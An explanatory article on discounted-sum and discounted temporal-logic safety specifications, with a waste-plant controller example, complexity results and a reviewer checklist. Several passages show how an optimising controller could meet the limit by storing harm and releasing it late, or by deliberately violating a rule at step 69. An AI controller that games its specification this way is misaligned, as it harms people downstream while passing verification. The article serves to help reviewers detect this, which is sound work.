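# Discounted-sum specifications and the vanishing weight of distant harm

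## What a discounted-sum specification says

A discounted-sum specification is a mathematical limit on the harm a system may do over time. The designer assigns a cost to each step the system takes, multiplies each cost by a factor that shrinks as the steps go by, adds up the results and sets a maximum for the total. Such limits are common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and are also used in formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove that a system behaves as intended. The shrinking factor makes the mathematics much easier, but it also means that harm that comes late enough has almost no effect on whether the system complies.

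### Policy, world model, specification and verifier

For example, a controller might run a waste-treatment plant on a river. Each hour it decides how much waste to treat, how much to send to a holding pond and how much to release into the river untreated. Each hour is one step, and the cost of a step is the tonnes of untreated waste that reach the river in that hour. A run is a complete sequence of steps, possibly infinite. The controller follows a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far.

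An engineer needs a world model to check a policy before anyone switches the plant on. A world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, and here it covers how the pond fills, how often it rains and how fast the plant can treat the water. Much of the literature uses a Markov decision process, a world model in which an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

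*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general framework for AI safety out of such parts. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permissible range. The framework's world models are more general than Markov decision processes, because they can assign a set of probability distributions to an action when the modeller doesn't know which one is right.

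A limit on a discounted sum can serve as the specification in more than one way. The function's value could be 1 if the policy's expected discounted sum is within the budget and 0 if it isn't, or it could be the probability that a run stays within the budget. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded measures of how good or bad the world is. They argue that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. A discounted sum of bounded costs is always bounded, but an undiscounted total over an infinite run may not be.

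The verifier's guarantee covers the specification as written, relative to the world model. A proof that the plant satisfies the limit is valid even if the limit is a bad one.

### The sum and the budget

Write c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs at steps 0, 1 and 2, and λ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discounted sum of a run is

c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + λ³c₃ + …

and the specification requires this sum to be at most B, the budget. Some authors write the same thing the other way up. Boker and Henzinger (2014), in *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata*, divide the cost at step t by the t-th power of a number greater than 1, so that their factor of 2 corresponds to λ = 1/2 here.

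Suppose that the plant has λ = 0.99 and B = 10. The controller could then release ten tonnes in hour 0 and nothing ever again. It could also release 0.1 tonnes every hour for ever, because a constant cost c adds up to c/(1 − λ), and 0.1/0.01 is 10. Everything else about the specification follows from the weights:

| Step | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.00098 |
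| 100 | 0.366 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² |

With λ = 0.99, a tonne at step 100 still counts for more than a third of a tonne, but a tonne at step 1,000 counts for about one part in 23,000. With λ = 0.5, the weight falls below a thousandth by step 10. By step 1,075, double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, so the cost adds nothing to the total when a computer evaluates the sum term by term. The length of a step determines how soon these weights apply in real time. At one step an hour, the plant reaches step 1,000 in six weeks.

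### A limit on every run, or on the average run

Rain and breakdowns are random, so one policy can produce many different runs, and a specification must define how the budget applies to them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common kinds of safety constraint, two of which put a budget on a discounted sum of costs. The more popular one requires the expected sum to be within the budget. The other requires the sum to be within the budget with probability 1, which for practical purposes means on every run.

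A limit on the expected sum is much weaker than a limit on every run. A policy with a 1% chance of releasing 500 tonnes in hour 0 and a 99% chance of releasing nothing has an expected sum of 5, which is within a budget of 10, yet one run in a hundred reaches fifty times the budget. An expected limit restricts such runs a little. If costs are never negative, the chance that a run reaches k times the budget is at most 1/k. A reviewer would be wrong to read "the discounted cost is at most 10" as a promise about each run.

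The stricter form can make training harder. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a constraint that must hold with probability 1 makes all violations equally bad, so an agent that violates it may get little signal about how to improve.

Both forms measure from step 0. Gan and Mandal (2026) object to this in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* because low costs early on can offset high costs later, and under an expected limit, high-cost runs can average out against low-cost ones. They propose bounding the expected discounted cost of what is still to come after every history the policy can reach. The weights start again from 1 each time, and the threshold depends on the current state. Under this rule, a large release planned for hour 1,000 counts in full at that hour.

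The change also affects what kind of policy the system needs. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where one action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The threshold for later cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second. A policy that looks only at the current state can never take the rewarding action, because the process might have started in the first state, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state earns λ/2 on average. Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm for policies with memory that comes as close as desired to the best reward if small violations of the thresholds are acceptable. They also prove that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in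 computer science is false.

### The agent's discount and the specification's discount

A problem can have two discount factors, one for the agent's reward, which describes how much the agent gains from good results that come late, and one for the cost in the specification, which describes how much late harm people are prepared to accept. The two factors can differ. Wachi and colleagues give them separate symbols, whereas *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the standard constrained problem with a single factor for both. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but adds up the costs at full weight over a fixed number of steps.

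Using the same discount factor for reward and cost has a technical advantage. A common way to train under a constraint is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. If both streams have the same discount factor, the difference is itself an ordinary discounted reward, and standard algorithms apply to it unchanged. But a number that somebody picked to make learning work can then determine how much distant harm is acceptable, without anyone having considered that question. Anyone reviewing a specification should therefore ask specifically which discount factor applies to the cost.

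### Why people discount

The simplest reason to discount is that many systems have no scheduled end, and an endless sum of costs is usually infinite. A plant that leaks one kilogram an hour and a plant that leaks a hundred tonnes an hour have the same infinite total. Discounting makes both totals finite, and the second plant's is far larger. The main alternative, the long-run average cost per step, has the opposite bias. Boker and Henzinger observe that averaging relates to the end of the sequence and discounting more to its beginning. A disaster that lasts a million hours and then stops adds nothing to a long-run average.

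Discounting also makes algorithms converge. A standard method starts with a guess at the future cost from each state, then replaces each guess with the immediate cost plus λ times the guess for the next state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d before this update, they differ by at most λd after it. When λ < 1, the update is therefore a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point. At λ = 0.99 the error halves about every 69 rounds, but at λ = 1 this argument no longer guarantees convergence.

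Discounting also helps when the quantity of interest isn't a sum. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, uses an equation from Fisac and colleagues that tracks the worst value of a safety measure along a run. The undiscounted equation is not a contraction and gives a learning algorithm no usable target. The discounted version has exactly one solution, which approaches the undiscounted answer as the discount factor approaches 1. The factor can also stand for the chance that an episode continues.

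Discounted sums have a precedent in economics, which *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) traces to Samuelson's 1937 model. In that model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of rewards, with earlier ones usually weighing more. The paper also cites a 1955 result by Strotz that explains the appeal of using powers of λ as weights. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With weights of the form λᵗ this reversal can't happen, because the comparison depends only on the gap between the two dates. Strotz showed that no other discount that depends only on the delay has this property.

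It is doubtful how far the precedent applies to harm. According to *Valuing the future* (2003), economists justify discounting by people's preference for having things now, and the practice is universal in economic analysis but still controversial. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) questions whether there is good reason to discount moral value, since future lives could count for as much as present ones, but concedes that the difficulty of predicting distant consequences makes some discounting hard to avoid. The costs in a safety specification are mostly harms to other people, and the plant operator's preference for having things now is no reason to give less weight to a later poisoning.

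Engineers also object to discounting. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe the discount factor as an arbitrary number with little engineering meaning, and they derive conditions under which discounting makes a planner fail to reach its goal. They prefer to define the true cost, such as time or energy, and let the task end when the system reaches the goal, which keeps the total finite without a discount.

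### The distant bug and the scheduled harm

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar made the best-known case for discounting in specifications in *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003). They argued that, for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the far future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". They therefore developed discounted versions of standard system properties, for systems with random behaviour and for systems of several interacting components, and claimed two mathematical benefits.

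The first is robustness, meaning that a small change to a system causes only a small change in its discounted properties. If one machine never fails and another fails with probability one in a billion at each step, the chance of ever failing is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, although hardly any observer could tell them apart. If a first failure at step t instead counts as λᵗ, then at λ = 0.99 the second machine's expected value is about one in ten million, close to the first machine's 0.

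The second benefit is that an algorithm can compute discounted values to any desired precision. If no single cost exceeds 1 and λ = 0.99, the costs from step 1,000 onwards together add at most 0.0043 to the sum, so the algorithm can often stop there if two correct decimals are enough.

Even a very good approximation may not settle whether a value very close to the budget is above or below it. A discounted-sum automaton is a finite-state machine that assigns discounted sums to sequences of events, and one can ask whether it gives every sequence a value within a threshold. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly on every input in finite time. Boker and Henzinger reported in 2014 that nobody knew whether the threshold question is decidable for discount factors in general.

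The argument of De Alfaro and colleagues is reasonable for bugs. If a defect will not cause a failure for ten years, somebody may find it before then, or the system may be out of service. But this reasoning assumes that the date of the failure is fixed. It is much weaker when the policy can choose the date of a harm, because the discount then becomes a reason to choose a late one.

The controller at the waste plant can do this. Suppose treatment is expensive, the controller earns reward for saving money, and it leaves 20 tonnes of waste an hour untreated. If this waste goes straight into the river, the discounted sum is about 2,000, or two hundred times the budget. If the controller stores the waste in the pond for 1,000 hours and then empties the pond in a single hour, 20,000 tonnes reach the river and the discounted sum is 0.86. Even if it repeats this every 1,000 hours forever, the sum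 still rounds to 0.86. The policy satisfies the specification with most of the budget unused, so a sound verifier will certify it.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system optimises strongly against it. They also require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. A perfect model of the pond would meet that requirement without changing the result, because the discount already makes the release at hour 1,000 irrelevant to the specification.

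## Calculating how much later harm a specification permits

At any point in a run, the budget and the costs so far determine how much harm the specification still permits. This remaining allowance is easiest to express as the discounted sum of costs still permitted, counting the current step as step 0. The allowance can grow during the run, and if the cost of each step is bounded, it can grow so large that nothing the system does afterwards can exceed the budget.

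### The remaining allowance

Write gₜ for the allowance just before step t. It starts at g₀ = B, and if step t costs a, the next allowance is

gₜ₊₁ = (gₜ − a)/λ.

Subtracting the step's release removes what has been used up, and dividing by λ moves the start of the discounting to the next step. A tonne released in the next hour counts as only λ tonnes now, so the remaining allowance permits 1/λ times as much when measured from the next hour. With λ = 0.99 and B = 10, a plant that releases five tonnes in hour 0 has an allowance of 5/0.99, or about 5.05 tonnes, at hour 1, while a plant that releases nothing has 10/0.99, or about 10.10 tonnes.

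Applying the rule t times gives

gₜ = (B − c₀ − λc₁ − … − λᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁)/λᵗ.

The numerator is the unspent part of the budget, so when costs are never negative, a run complies if and only if its allowance never falls below zero. Wachi and colleagues, who call the allowance the remaining safety budget, use this to replace the limit on the total with a rule that no step may cost more than the allowance at that step. When the limit is on the expected sum, they apply the same rule to averages, so a single run can have a negative allowance even though the policy complies.

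*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy the allowance as an input. Because the allowance is the unspent budget divided by λᵗ, its next value depends only on its current value and the harm done in the current step. If the policy received only the unspent budget, it would also need to know the time to work out how much harm is still permitted. The method penalises the agent whenever the allowance is negative, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train it.

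Sootla and colleagues describe the available budget as diminishing over time, which is true of the unspent part, since it never rises. But the number the policy receives rises after every hour in which the plant releases less than (1 − λ) times the current allowance. With an allowance of 10 and λ = 0.99, the number stays the same if the plant releases 0.1 tonnes, which it could do every hour for ever. Sootla and colleagues also report that a policy trained on one budget can work with others, because a different budget is just a different starting value. By the same logic, a plant that has run clean for 69 hours is in the same position as a new plant with twice the budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists *Sauté RL* as related work, among several methods that include a budget or a running cost in the state.

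The system may be unable to comply even with a positive allowance. If the pond is nearly full and heavy rain is on the way, some release may be unavoidable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore calculates, for each state, the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy could achieve from there. The state is safe for a given allowance if this minimum doesn't exceed it. If the minimum is 3 and the allowance is 2, no policy can keep the expected discounted cost within the allowance.

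### When every continuation complies

The allowance also has an upper threshold, at or above which every continuation complies. If each step can do at most C harm, the worst continuation does C at every step, and its discounted total, C/(1 − λ), is the threshold. Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2022), in *Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification*, give the same maximum as C·d/(d − 1), where d = 1/λ.

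The allowance can't fall below the threshold again. If it stands exactly at C/(1 − λ) and the next step costs the full C, the new allowance is

(C/(1 − λ) − C)/λ = C/(1 − λ),

which is where it was before. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, describe a limit in this position as resolved and prove that it stays resolved whatever happens next. They call the allowance a gap value and store it as part of an automaton's state. Boker and Henzinger had used a closely related gap to compare two computations on the same input, one of which has cost more so far. If the gap is too large, no later saving can make up for it, and their algorithm can discard the more expensive computation.

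Suppose the plant's outfall pipe can carry at most one tonne an hour, so that C = 1. The threshold is then 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, ten times the budget. The allowance is 99.9 after 229 clean hours and 100.9 after 230. After less than ten days without a release, therefore, the limit no longer constrains the plant, which can release a tonne every hour for ever and still comply. The discounted sum of such a run is 0.99²³⁰ × 100, or 9.91, which is within the budget of 10.

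The general formula for the number of harmless steps is

n = ln(C/(B(1 − λ))) / ln(1/λ), rounded up.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight. When the weights are powers of λ, this is the logarithm of ε to base λ, rounded up. The budget here is a tenth of the worst possible sum, so the limit stops restricting a plant that has done no harm so far once the remaining weight is at most a tenth of the total. This happens after 230 steps, which is the effective horizon for ε = 0.1.

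A smaller budget only postpones this moment. Cutting the budget from 10 to 1 delays the moment from 230 hours to 459. Each further tenfold cut adds about 229 hours, and only a budget of zero stops the growth.

The plant doesn't have to be harmless at the start either. It could release a tonne an hour for the first ten hours, which uses 9.56 of the budget. The allowance is then 0.48, too little for another tonne. If the plant then releases nothing for 531 hours, the allowance passes 100, and from hour 541 onwards it can release a tonne every hour forever.

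Bertrand and colleagues prove that the limit also eventually stops constraining every run whose full discounted sum, S, is strictly below the budget B. The unspent budget is always at least B − S, so the allowance at step t is at least (B − S)/λᵗ. However small B − S is, this eventually exceeds the threshold C/(1 − λ). For a plant that releases 0.099 tonnes an hour, just under the sustainable rate, the allowance reaches the threshold after 677 hours. The limit stays in force forever only on runs that use up the budget exactly, such as a constant release of 0.1 tonnes an hour.

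These numbers come from a benchmark setting in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), where Ma, Guan and colleagues trained simulated robots with a cost discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They assigned a cost of 1 to each dangerous action and 0 otherwise, and wanted dangerous actions on at most 10% of steps. To convert this rate into a discounted budget, they assumed that dangerous actions occur evenly over time, which gives 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

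The assumption is reasonable for a robot that makes occasional mistakes, but the resulting budget doesn't enforce it. A robot could act safely for 230 steps and dangerously for the other 770, and its discounted sum would be 9.91. This is within the budget, although the designers intended a limit of 100 dangerous actions in an episode.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same conversion in reverse, multiplying a total budget by 1 − λ to run an algorithm that needs a limit for each step. For the plant, this turns 10 back into 0.1 tonnes an hour. The two limits agree for a constant release. When releases vary, keeping every hour at or below 0.1 tonnes still guarantees that the plant stays within the budget of 10, but a plant can stay within that budget and release far more than 0.1 tonnes in a late hour.

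### Single harms and three test runs

If the plant can release more than 1 tonne in a step, it can also concentrate the harm in one step. After t harmless steps, the largest single release that complies is B/λᵗ. At λ = 0.99, this limit doubles about every 69 steps, rising from 10 tonnes at hour 0 to about 1,500 at hour 500 and about 232,000 at hour 1,000. By hour 2,000 it is over five billion tonnes, so in practice only the size of the pond limits the release.

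Three runs are useful for testing any specification of this kind. All three comply with λ = 0.99 and B = 10. The second and third need an outfall that can carry more than one tonne an hour.

| Run | Costs | Discounted sum | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for 230 steps, then 1 at every step for ever | 9.91 | infinite |
| 2 | 1,000 at step 1,000, otherwise 0 | 0.043 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 5 at step 0, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 |

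Run 2 causes two hundred times as much harm as run 3, but its discounted sum is less than a hundredth as large. A reviewer who saw only the discounted sums would rank run 2 as by far the safest of the three. The reviewer would correctly rank run 1 as the worst, but it still passes.

Run 3 serves as a control. Lowering the budget to 4 would reject run 3 and, as written, run 1, but it would still accept run 2 and a version of run 1 that waits 321 steps instead of 230. A change that deals with postponed harm should reject runs 1 and 2 but need not reject run 3, because whether five tonnes in the first hour are acceptable is a separate question about the river.

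### Weights other than powers of λ

One might hope to avoid the problem with weights that fall more slowly. Any weights with a finite total have the same weakness, however. Let the weights be w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, with a finite total W. The weight left from step n onwards, or the tail, is

Tₙ = W − (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁).

The sum in brackets approaches W as n grows, because W is defined as its limit, so Tₙ approaches zero. If no step can do more than C harm, a run that is harmless before step n has a weighted sum of at most C·Tₙ. Once n is large enough, this is below any given positive budget, and every continuation complies. Each weight is at most as large as the tail it belongs to, so the weights approach zero too, and a run with a single harm of any size complies if the harm comes late enough.

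Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares several such sequences. One, which he calls quadratic, gives step t a weight of 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), counting from t = 0. The weights sum to 1, and the tail from step n sums to 1/(n + 1). Under these weights and a budget of 0.1, a plant could again release 0.1 tonnes an hour for ever. It could also release a tonne every hour for ever after only nine clean hours, rather than 230, because the quadratic weights fall much faster at the start, although they fall more slowly in the long run.

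These weights interest Hutter because they make an agent more farsighted as it gets older. At step t, he divides the value of the future by the total remaining weight, and under quadratic weights the period that matters to the agent grows in proportion to its age. A specification with a budget fixed at step 0 never rescales the weights this way, so late harm still counts for as little as it did at the start.

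The proof does not show how soon the tail becomes small, which can matter in practice. For one of Hutter's sequences, with weights 1/(k ln² k), the tail is roughly 1/ln k. It falls to about a tenth when k is around 22,000 but to a hundredth only when k is around 10⁴³. If the budget is small enough, no real plant would run long enough for constant harm from then on to comply. The largest single harm permitted would still grow somewhat faster than in proportion to time.

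With weights 1/(1 + t), whose total is infinite, the weight of a single harm still approaches zero as t grows. A release of H tonnes at step t counts as H/(1 + t), so a budget of 10 permits about 10,000 tonnes at step 1,000, and run 2 complies. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound from any starting point. A constant harm at every step, however small and however late it begins, therefore eventually exceeds any finite budget, so run 1 fails.

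Constant harm can take a very long time to violate the specification, though. If the plant starts releasing a tonne an hour at step 230, the weighted sum doesn't reach 10 until about step five million, nearly 580 years later. These weights also permit an infinite total of harm if the harm becomes rare enough. Releasing one tonne at each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on gives a weighted sum of about 1.26. These weights rule out constant harm in principle, but a reviewer would still have to check whether they do so within the life of the system.

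### A procedure for reviewers

The following checks need only a pocket calculator and apply to weights that are powers of λ.

1. Write down λ (the cost's discount factor, not the reward's), B, the duration of a step and C, the largest cost that a single step can have in the world model.

2. Calculate C/(1 − λ). If B is at least as large, every run complies and the specification rules out nothing.

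3. Otherwise, calculate n from the formula above and convert it into hours or years. A system that causes no harm for that long can afterwards cause the maximum harm at every step. If n is shorter than the planned service life, the specification doesn't limit sustained harm over that life.

4. Calculate B/λᵗ for the dates that matter, such as the first inspection and the end of the service life. If the result is larger than the worst single harm the system could cause, a system that has been harmless until then may cause that harm and still comply.

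5. Adapt the three test runs to the system and calculate their totals with and without discounting. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests that an algorithm could learn from discounted risk but use the undiscounted figure, which is never lower, to decide when it has accepted too much risk. It considers the cost of keeping both estimates minor.

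6. If the system is already running, apply the recurrence to its log to find the current allowance, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with that number in place of B, counting time from now. Rounding errors grow by the same factor 1/λ at every step, so use exact fractions if the run is close to its budget.

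## Temporal logic with discounting

A discounted sum needs a numerical value for every step, but many safety requirements are statements about events, such as "the plant never releases untreated waste". Engineers write such statements in temporal logic. Some versions of temporal logic also discount the future, so a late violation of a "never" requirement counts less than an early one.

### From true or false to a number

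Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs by combining basic statements about a single step, such as "waste reaches the river", with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators for time. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from LTL formulas, defines "eventually p" as requiring p to hold at least once in the future, and "always p" as requiring p to hold at every step from now on. "p until q" requires q to hold at some step and p to hold at every step before it. A formula is either true or false of a run, so "always no release" is equally false whether the plant releases waste at step 0 or at step 1,000,000.

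*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) presents a logic for measuring how well a system meets its specification. If a specification requires that every request eventually get a response, ordinary LTL gives the same verdict whether the responses are quick or very slow. In the paper's logic, a formula has a value between 0 and 1. A basic statement has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. The logic keeps the ordinary operators and adds a discounted "until" for each discounting function η, which can be any strictly decreasing function from step numbers to values between 0 and 1 that tends to 0. Both λⁱ and 1/(i + 1) qualify.

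Write pⱼ and qⱼ for the values of p and q from step j onwards. The value of the discounted "p until q" is the largest value (strictly, the supremum), over all steps i, of

min(η(i)qᵢ, η(0)p₀, η(1)p₁, …, η(i − 1)pᵢ₋₁).

"Eventually harm" is "true until harm", so every pⱼ is 1. Because η decreases, η(0) to η(i − 1) are larger than η(i), so the minimum for each i is η(i)qᵢ. If the first harm comes at step n, the largest of these minimums is η(n), which is the value of "eventually harm". "Always no harm" is the negation of "eventually harm", so its value is 1 − η(n), or 1 if harm never occurs. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, give the same value for λ = 1/2 and note that a violation in the far future hardly lowers the value.

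With η(i) = 0.99ⁱ, a first violation at step 229 leaves a value of 0.8999 and one at step 230 leaves 0.9009. A threshold of 0.9 therefore tolerates any violation from step 230 on. The plant's budget of 10 requires the same number of clean steps, because both calculations depend on when 0.99ⁱ falls to 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only delays the first tolerated violation to step 459. A threshold of exactly 1 rejects every violation, much as a budget of zero does.

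Unlike a discounted sum, this value doesn't accumulate. Only the first violation counts, which changes how the three test runs compare:

| Run | First release | Value of discounted "always no release" |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one tonne at every step from step 230 | step 230 | 0.901 |
| 2: 1,000 tonnes at step 1,000 | step 1,000 | 0.99996 |
| 3: five tonnes at step 0 | step 0 | 0 |

The run with the least harm gets the worst possible value, and the other two pass a threshold of 0.9. Run 1's value would be the same if the plant released a single tonne at step 230 and then stopped.

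### Why the check terminates

Almagor and colleagues apply the logic to a finite graph of states and possible transitions, without probabilities. The value of a formula in such a system is the lowest value that any run gives it (strictly, the infimum). The threshold model-checking problem is to decide whether this value is at least some number v. They prove that the problem is decidable for any set of discounting functions. Decidability isn't obvious, because a discounted formula can take infinitely many values, and an automaton tracking them all would need infinitely many states.

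The plant with a threshold of 0.9 shows how the proof works. To refute the specification, the algorithm looks for a run on which the discounted "eventually release" has a value above 0.1. If step 0 is clean, the rest of the run, measured from step 1, must have a value above 0.1/0.99. After i clean steps the requirement is 0.1/0.99ⁱ, which grows by the same factor 1/λ as the remaining allowance. After 230 clean steps it exceeds 1, the highest possible value, so the algorithm abandons that branch. Only 230 different requirements occur before then, and each becomes a state of an ordinary finite automaton.

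Nested formulas add more requirements, but each new threshold belongs to a smaller subformula, so the total stays finite. The algorithm then combines the automaton with the system and searches for a run that ends in a repeating loop, as for ordinary LTL.

Nakagawa and Hasuo call the idea behind this an event horizon, a time after which nothing can change the answer. The horizon lets the algorithm terminate, but it also makes the algorithm overlook late harm. At a threshold of 1 there is no horizon, because the algorithm then requires a value above 0, and dividing 0 by 0.99 still gives 0. In that case the algorithm replaces the discounted "eventually" with the ordinary one.

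When the discounting functions are powers of λ, the problem is in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula and the threshold. Ordinary LTL is also in PSPACE, so a designer can't justify a discounted "always" by saying that the undiscounted one would be too hard to check.

### What an average does to the logic

Designers often want to trade one goal against another. In an example from Nakagawa and Hasuo, one event should happen soon and another should be delayed as long as possible, with equal weight on each goal. Expressing this requires an average operator, which takes half the sum of the values of two formulas. Almagor and colleagues prove that adding this operator makes model checking undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

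Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test for zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it halts. A run can spell out the history of a program by writing a counter value i as a block of i letters a. The formula "a until not a", with discounting, then has the value η(i) on that block. For two blocks of lengths i and j, the smaller of two averages,

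min((η(i) + 1 − η(j))/2, (η(j) + 1 − η(i))/2) = 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2,

equals 1/2 exactly when i = j, because a strictly decreasing function never takes the same value twice. A longer formula of this kind can check every update of both counters, and some run gives it the value 1/2 exactly when the program halts with both counters at zero. An algorithm for model checking would therefore solve the halting problem.

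The same operator does not cause this problem in a branching-time logic. Formulas in such a logic describe the tree of possible futures from a state, and must specify whether each temporal operator applies to some future or all of them. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues had added discounting and weighted averages to a logic of this kind in *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2005), again aiming for robustness to small changes in the system. Almagor and colleagues report that model checking for that logic takes only polynomial time, but they describe its expressive power as limited.

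An error in a large counter lowers the value only slightly, so the difficulty is telling 1/2 from numbers very close to it. Nakagawa and Hasuo avoid this difficulty with an algorithm that takes a system, a formula and a margin ε, and finds a run whose value is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm also works with averages, although their experiments suggest that these add substantially to the computation required.

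A margin is necessary in any case, because a best run may not exist. Suppose the plant's formula is "eventually empty the pond" in the ordinary sense and "never empty the pond" in the discounted sense. Emptying the pond for the first time at step n gives a value of 1 − 0.99ⁿ, while never emptying it gives 0. Waiting one more step always gives a higher value, so no run is best. With a margin of 0.01, any run that first empties the pond at step 459 or later is good enough.

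### Several agents with different discounts

A plant's operator, its regulator and the town downstream may all influence a run and may discount the future differently. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) combines the discounted "until" with strategy logic, in which a formula can require one agent to have a strategy that works whatever the others do. Each agent's goal can have its own discounting function. The logic can also express a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

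In one of their examples, Ann and Bob interview three candidates in turn and hire the first one they both accept. The value of Ann's goal is 1 if they hire the second candidate at any time, and otherwise falls slowly with the delay. Bob wants to hire anyone, and the value of his goal halves at every step. In one equilibrium, Bob accepts everybody, but his impatience doesn't help him because he can't hire without Ann, and she rejects the first candidate. They hire the second, which gives Ann's goal a value of 1 and Bob's a value of 0.25.

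If strategies depend only on the current state, threshold model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as for LTL. If strategies can depend on the whole history and the discounts are powers of λ, Mittelmann and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the complexity that gains one exponential for each alternation between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". This bound is no worse than the one for strategy logic without discounting.

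### Learning from discounted formulas

Reinforcement learning can use discounting without changing what a formula means. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) designs rewards and discount factors so that a policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying an ordinary LTL formula. The discount only helps compute the policy, and a late violation of the formula counts as much as an early one.

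In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) put the discount into the formula itself. They note that the optimal policy for a discounted "always p" delays the first violation as long as possible. They discount because no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy for every ordinary LTL formula from a number of samples fixed in advance, unless it knows something about the transition probabilities. With discounting, such algorithms exist. They also note that some methods for turning ordinary LTL into discounted rewards depend on parameters that a learner in an unknown environment doesn't have.

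They illustrate the problem with a safe state and two actions, one of which is always safe while the other leads out of the state with a small probability δ. A learner can't tell them apart without trying them often enough for the rare event to occur, and the number of tries needed is unknown. With discounting, any policy scores well if δ is small enough, just as a machine that very rarely fails has almost the same discounted value as one that never does. The learning problem becomes solvable because the formula gives the two actions nearly equal values.

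In another example, two goals conflict. Suppose the plant should finish a job soon and never release waste, both with λ = 0.99, but finishing the job requires a release. If the plant complies for k steps and then releases waste, the value is the smaller of 0.99ᵏ and 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is largest at k = 69. The best policy is therefore to comply for 69 steps and then violate the safety requirement on purpose. The policy has to count the steps, and their number grows as λ approaches 1. If a formula contains several different discount factors, the policy may need unlimited memory.

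More recent work has also kept the discount out of the formula. *SpecRLBench* defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the probability of satisfying the ordinary formula. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that discounted rewards give more weight to a system's behaviour before it settles down, and uses the long-run average reward instead. Its method learns policies for absolute liveness requirements, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. The requirement "always no release" is not in this class, because a single release violates it.

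*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) turns formulas into monitors that reward an agent as it runs. The formulas take values between 0 and 1 but have no discounting operators. Once a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives the same zero or negative reward at every remaining step, so the agent can't make up for the violation later.

Even so, if the agent's objective discounts these penalties, those that begin late hardly affect its total reward. Anyone evaluating such an agent should check both the total reward and whether the monitor detected a violation.

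### When a late violation should count as failure

Discounting is appropriate when an event is better the later it happens. Almagor and colleagues describe an error-correcting procedure for a disk that causes more errors at first but repairs more the longer it runs. The designer doesn't want the procedure to stop early, so 1 − η(n) is a sensible score. The same score can be sensible for comparing pumps by how long they last, if the policy doesn't affect when they break. A violation should count as plain failure if the harm would be just as bad later and the policy can affect when it happens.

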